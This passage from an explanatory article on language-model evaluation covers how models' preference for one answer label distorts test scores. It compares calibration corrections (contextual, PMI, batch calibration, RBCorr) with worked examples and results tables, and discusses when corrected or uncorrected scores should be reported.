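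This is partly because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and the true answer to such a question often denies something. The result shows only that the cues are available, since a model may get the same answers right through knowledge. But a high score is weaker evidence of knowledge when such a simple rule gets more than two-thirds of the answers right.

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the problem by removing question pairs. Their program scores each pair by how strongly its two answers follow the overall pattern, removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any pair that doesn't push the AUC above that limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528, and the researchers released them as TruthfulQA-476.

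The same classifier found even stronger cues in HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognize made-up answers. Its AUC there was 0.973, largely because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. On PIQA, its AUC was only 0.509.

A low AUC on these six features doesn't rule out other cues. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained only on the answer options scored 83 percent on the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, well above what the six features achieve. Some of that score may come from real knowledge, because a model can recognize many of the answers as false without seeing the question.

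## Correcting for the preference and what the corrected score means

If a fixed label offset causes a constant answer, a tester who has the model's log-odds can estimate the offset, subtract it and read the answers again. Researchers call this *calibration*, and Zhao and colleagues compare it to zeroing a weighing scale before use. (In statistics the word usually means something else, namely that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.)

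With two labels, all the corrections below follow one rule. Let L(x) be the label log-odds for question x, positive when the model favors Yes. Then the corrected answer is Yes when

L(x) > c

Without a correction, c is 0. The corrections differ in how the tester chooses c.

| Correction | Value of c | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds when "N/A" replaces the question | A few extra runs per prompt |
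| Query-conditional PMI | Log-odds for the same question without the solved examples | One extra run per question |
| Batch calibration | Average log-odds over the test questions | A batch of questions, but no answer key |
| RBCorr | Average log-odds over a small label-balanced set | About 100 questions with known answers |

### How each correction works

For contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with two labeled film reviews and then "N/A" as the review to label. A model with no preference would give Positive a probability of 50 percent, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8 percent. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability it received on the empty input:

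corrected score of label y = P(y | question) / P(y | "N/A")

Suppose a real review gets 0.58 for Positive and 0.42 for Negative. The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to Negative. This is the same as subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds of Positive. The researchers averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs in their experiments: "N/A", a blank and a marker that stands for a hidden word. The correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points.

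*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how much more probable an answer becomes once the model has read the question:

PMI = ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer)]

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of this to stop rare wordings such as "U.S. of A." from losing to common ones. They estimated the denominator by giving the model only a short generic ending, such as "? the answer is:". In their study of label words, Guo and Yuan used the same question without the solved examples instead, which gives

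corrected log-odds = L(x with examples) − L(x without examples)

If the model can partly judge a review without examples, the number subtracted contains evidence as well as offset, so this version of the correction probably discards some of the evidence.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the offset from the test questions themselves. They average each label's log-probability over a batch of M questions and subtract the average. With two labels, this becomes

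corrected log-odds = L(x) − [L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … + L(x_M)] / M

About ten unlabeled questions were enough for good results, and a tester can keep updating the average as more questions arrive.

RBCorr, the method of Bhatt and Ivanova, does the same subtraction with a balanced set:

1. Record the log-probability of each label for every question.
2. Draw 100 questions at random, with each label correct equally often.
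3. Average each label's log-probability over those 100 questions.
4. Subtract the averages from the log-probabilities for all the other questions, and choose the label with the higher result.

Bhatt and Ivanova tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions and found little benefit beyond 100.

### Correcting the six statements

In the earlier six-statement example, an offset of +2.5 made the model answer True every time. Batch calibration subtracts the average of the six log-odds, 2.55, from each of them.

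| Correct answer | Log-odds | Log-odds minus 2.55 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +4.5 | +1.95 | True |
| True | +3.7 | +1.15 | True |
| True | +3.1 | +0.55 | True |
| False | +2.0 | −0.55 | False |
| False | +1.4 | −1.15 | False |
| False | +0.6 | −1.95 | False |

All six answers are now right. The average is close to the real offset because the evidence for and against True nearly cancels out. Any c between 2.0 and 3.1 would work here, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact. But if contextual calibration gave log-odds of only +1.0 for "N/A", subtracting that would correct only the answer to the last statement and raise the score from three out of six to four.

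Batch calibration can fail when the batch is unbalanced. Suppose the batch contains only the three true statements and the first false one, with log-odds of 4.5, 3.7, 3.1 and 2.0. The average is 3.325, so the third statement's corrected score is −0.225 and the model wrongly calls it False. The corrected model gets three out of four right, the same as answering True every time. If the batch contains only the three true statements, the average is 3.77 and the corrected model gets just one right, while the uncorrected model gets all three.

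A tester with an answer key can avoid this by taking separate averages for the true and false statements. In the batch of four, those averages are 3.77 and 2.0, and their midpoint, 2.88, separates the statements correctly. RBCorr also avoids the problem, by using equal numbers of each label.

Reif and Schwartz also weight the labels equally, but they need only the solved examples already in the prompt. They remove one example at a time, have the model label it using the others, and estimate the offset from the results. With eight or 16 examples, this gave higher accuracy and less bias than contextual calibration and the random-word method of Fei and colleagues, although considerable bias remained.

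### What the corrections recovered

Guo and Yuan compared the corrections on 86 combinations of model and label pair, with eight examples in each prompt. They read the answers from the log-odds instead of from written replies. In 45 of the combinations, the model had collapsed to one label.

Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 failing combinations but broke two of the 41 that had been working. PMI repaired four and broke five. Batch calibration restored the balance between the labels in all 45 and accuracy in 36, of which 25 reached at least 89 percent.

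The 45 out of 45 is weak evidence of hidden ability. Subtracting the average from any set of numbers leaves some above zero and some below, so even meaningless log-odds would usually split fairly evenly. The 36 are much better evidence, because shifting the cut-off can't produce high accuracy unless the log-odds already rank most of the questions correctly.

In the other nine, the answers were balanced after the correction but still mostly unrelated to the questions. Guo and Yuan conclude that the log-odds there contained no information about the question, so a new cut-off could not help. The other corrections also failed on eight of the nine, but contextual calibration repaired the ninth, Llama-3 with the labels "ancient" and "modern". If that repair restored accuracy as well as balance, the log-odds were informative in that case and the average was a poor cut-off. Reporting the AUC for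 all nine would settle whether the log-odds were informative.

Contextual calibration often failed because the empty input showed only part of the offset. Guo and Yuan examined the 38 combinations in which one label made up at least 95 percent of the answers. Where the offset on the empty input was less than 55 percent of the average log-odds, the correction worked in none of the 18 cases. Where it was at least 80 percent, the correction worked in four cases out of five. The solved examples can also add to the offset. With "positive" and "negative" as labels, the correction worked for LLaDA with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the model again answered "positive" every time.

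In a follow-up with three new pairs of label words, batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions and raised accuracy to at least 70 percent in 207 of them. With four labels instead of two, it repaired 824 of 894, while contextual calibration repaired only 49.

### Word-in-Context and the trouble with "N/A"

Zhou and colleagues tested batch calibration on 13 tasks with Google's PaLM 2, using one solved example per label. The table shows some results for a small version (S) and a large one (L).

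| Task | Model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-in-Context | S | 50.7% | 50.6% | 61.1% |
| Word-in-Context | L | 51.4% | 55.6% | 64.8% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | S | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | L | 64.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| Are the sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | L | 73.2% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
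| Average of 13 tasks | S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Average of 13 tasks | L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent on Word-in-Context. Both versions of PaLM 2 also scored close to 50 percent, but moving the cut-off added 10 to 13 points, so their original scores did not mean they were only guessing. The same may have been true of GPT-3.

Contextual calibration did badly on QNLI with the small model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that "N/A" still carries information in a task that compares two texts. When both texts are "N/A", they match, which may make the model more likely to say that one answers the other. The correction then subtracts a preference that the model doesn't have on real questions.

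Batch calibration can also do harm, as it did on the paraphrase task. In a separate run without solved examples, it lowered the small model's accuracy on CB, a three-label test of whether one text implies another, from 85.7 to 67.9 percent. Holtzman and colleagues report that always giving one of CB's labels scores 8.9 percent, or 5 of the 56 questions. Because the labels are so unbalanced, pushing the model to use them equally probably created errors.

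For testers with some labeled data, Zhou and colleagues offer an adjustable version that subtracts γ times the average. A γ of 0 leaves the model uncorrected, and a γ of 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. The tester tries many values and keeps the one that works best on the labeled questions. This raised the small model's accuracy on CB from 75.0 to 83.9 percent when the prompt included solved examples, but its average accuracy over the 13 tasks rose by only one point.

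### RBCorr on 12 models

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were tuned to follow instructions. The largest gain came on yes/no questions from bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises such as "Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?" The correction raised the score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0 to 87.9 percent.

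The uncorrected results already suggested that a large gain was possible. The model gave one label to 91 percent of the questions (a measured bias of 0.41), so its accuracy could be at most 59 percent, which is what it scored. Nearly all of its answers with the other label must therefore have been right.

The correction also nearly closes the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. The tuned model led by 86.6 to 59.0 percent before the correction and by 88.7 to 87.9 percent after it. On this test, instruction tuning had mostly removed a lean toward one label and had added little to the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

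Removing a strong lean doesn't always raise accuracy much. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, the same base model gave one label about 80 percent of the time and scored 65.9 percent. RBCorr removed nearly all of the lean but raised accuracy only to 72.5 percent, so most of the errors had another cause.

On four-choice questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points across four groups of subjects. In social science, the model had chosen the four letters almost equally often and scored 69.7 percent. The correction gave it a strong preference, and its accuracy fell to 55.7 percent. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points. Batch calibration and RBCorr changed the four-choice scores of both versions by less than a point, as a correction should when there is little preference to correct.

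Reif and Schwartz had found similar problems on a much larger set of tasks. Contextual calibration improved the models' accuracy little or not at all, and it made instruction-tuned models' preference for certain answers considerably stronger.

### Why testers can't reuse a correction

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether an offset measured in one setting can be subtracted in another that differs only in the model, the prompt format or the dataset. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction that a correction made for the new setting would have achieved.

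| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Model (within a family) | 105 of 1,008 (10.4%) | −0.06 points |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10.4%) | −0.02 points |
| Dataset (same type of question) | 200 of 912 (21.9%) | +1.3 points |

The 80 percent standard is strict, particularly where the original gain was tiny. But on average, too, a correction borrowed from another model or prompt barely improved accuracy. So the offset isn't a stable trait of a model, and a tester has to estimate it again for every combination of model, prompt and dataset.

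### Should a test correct the preference or report it?

Researchers disagree about what to do with a preference once they find it. Bhatt and Ivanova treat it as a nuisance that hides a model's ability. They argue that removing it makes comparisons of reasoning fairer, and that if accuracy stays the same after removal, the tester learns that the preference wasn't causing the errors.

Hasan and colleagues accept that calibration can often remove such preferences, but they choose to report them through the floor. The best argument for this is that people normally use the uncorrected model. Someone who asks the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a question like those in bAbI gets an uncorrected answer from a model that is right 59 percent of the time. They have no batch of similar questions to average over, or balanced set of known answers, with which to correct it.

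Both sides can be right because their scores answer different questions.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected accuracy | How often is this model right with this prompt? |
| Floor | How often is it right on the label it handles worse? |
| Corrected accuracy | How often would it be right with a cut-off chosen for this test? |
| AUC of the log-odds | How well does it rank the questions, whatever the cut-off? |

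Whether the corrected or uncorrected score matters more depends on how the model will be used. Someone choosing a chatbot to use without modification needs the uncorrected score. A company that wants a small, cheap model to label a million documents may care more about the corrected score, because it can build the correction into its software. For this purpose, Bhatt and Ivanova suggest storing a correction for each prompt and type of question. Publishing both scores takes little extra work once the tester has the log-odds, and the gap between them shows how much the model's preference for one answer affects its score.

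A corrected score still depends on the test's balance. Suppose a corrected model is right on 88 percent of the Yes-questions and 88 percent of the No-questions, and a company uses it on 1,000 documents of which only 50 should get a Yes. It would correctly answer Yes for 44 of those 50 but wrongly answer Yes for 114 of the other 950, so most of its Yes answers would be wrong. A lean toward No would be sensible here, even though it would lower the score on a balanced test.

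Corrected log-odds may also differ from what the model writes. With "true" and "false" as labels and alternating examples, LLaDA-Instruct's log-odds gave the right answer for 65 to 94 percent of queries, depending on the number of examples, but its written replies were "true" 69 to 99 percent of the time. Guo and Yuan applied contextual calibration while the three diffusion models were writing their answers, and it cleanly repaired only four of 96 conditions. In one case it turned a fairly even split between "safe" and "unsafe" into a strong preference for one of them, and in another it raised the share of unreadable replies from 1 to 23 percent.

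### When the interface gives no probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, so a tester has no log-odds to subtract from. The tester can still compute the label rate, the per-label accuracies and the floor, which need only the written answers. Hasan and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini this way, alongside the open models.

The tester can also estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times with random sampling, though Bhatt and Ivanova warn that this may be less precise. Among the six statements, for example, the true statement with log-odds of 3.1 would get the answer False about 4 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and the false statement with log-odds of 2.0 would get it about 12 percent of the time. Over 20 runs, that is roughly one False against two or three, which is too small a difference to rank the statements reliably. A reliable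 ranking would take a few hundred runs per statement.

Some interfaces accept a *logit bias*, an amount that the software adds to the score of a chosen token before the model picks its next token. A tester could subtract 2.55 from the score of "True" and get the same six corrected answers as batch calibration. With random sampling off, the tester can also measure the log-odds by gradually lowering the score of "True" until the answer changes from True to False. If the answer changes when the score has been lowered by 2.0, the log-odds were 2.0.

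*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses the same kind of adjustment to steer longer replies, adding the same amounts at every step. According to the paper, the ideal adjustment normally depends on the text so far, so a fixed one can match it exactly only if the same pattern suits every step. A one-word answer largely avoids that problem. In a reply that reasons before it answers, an adjustment against "True" would also discourage the word throughout the reasoning, which could change the conclusion as well as the label.
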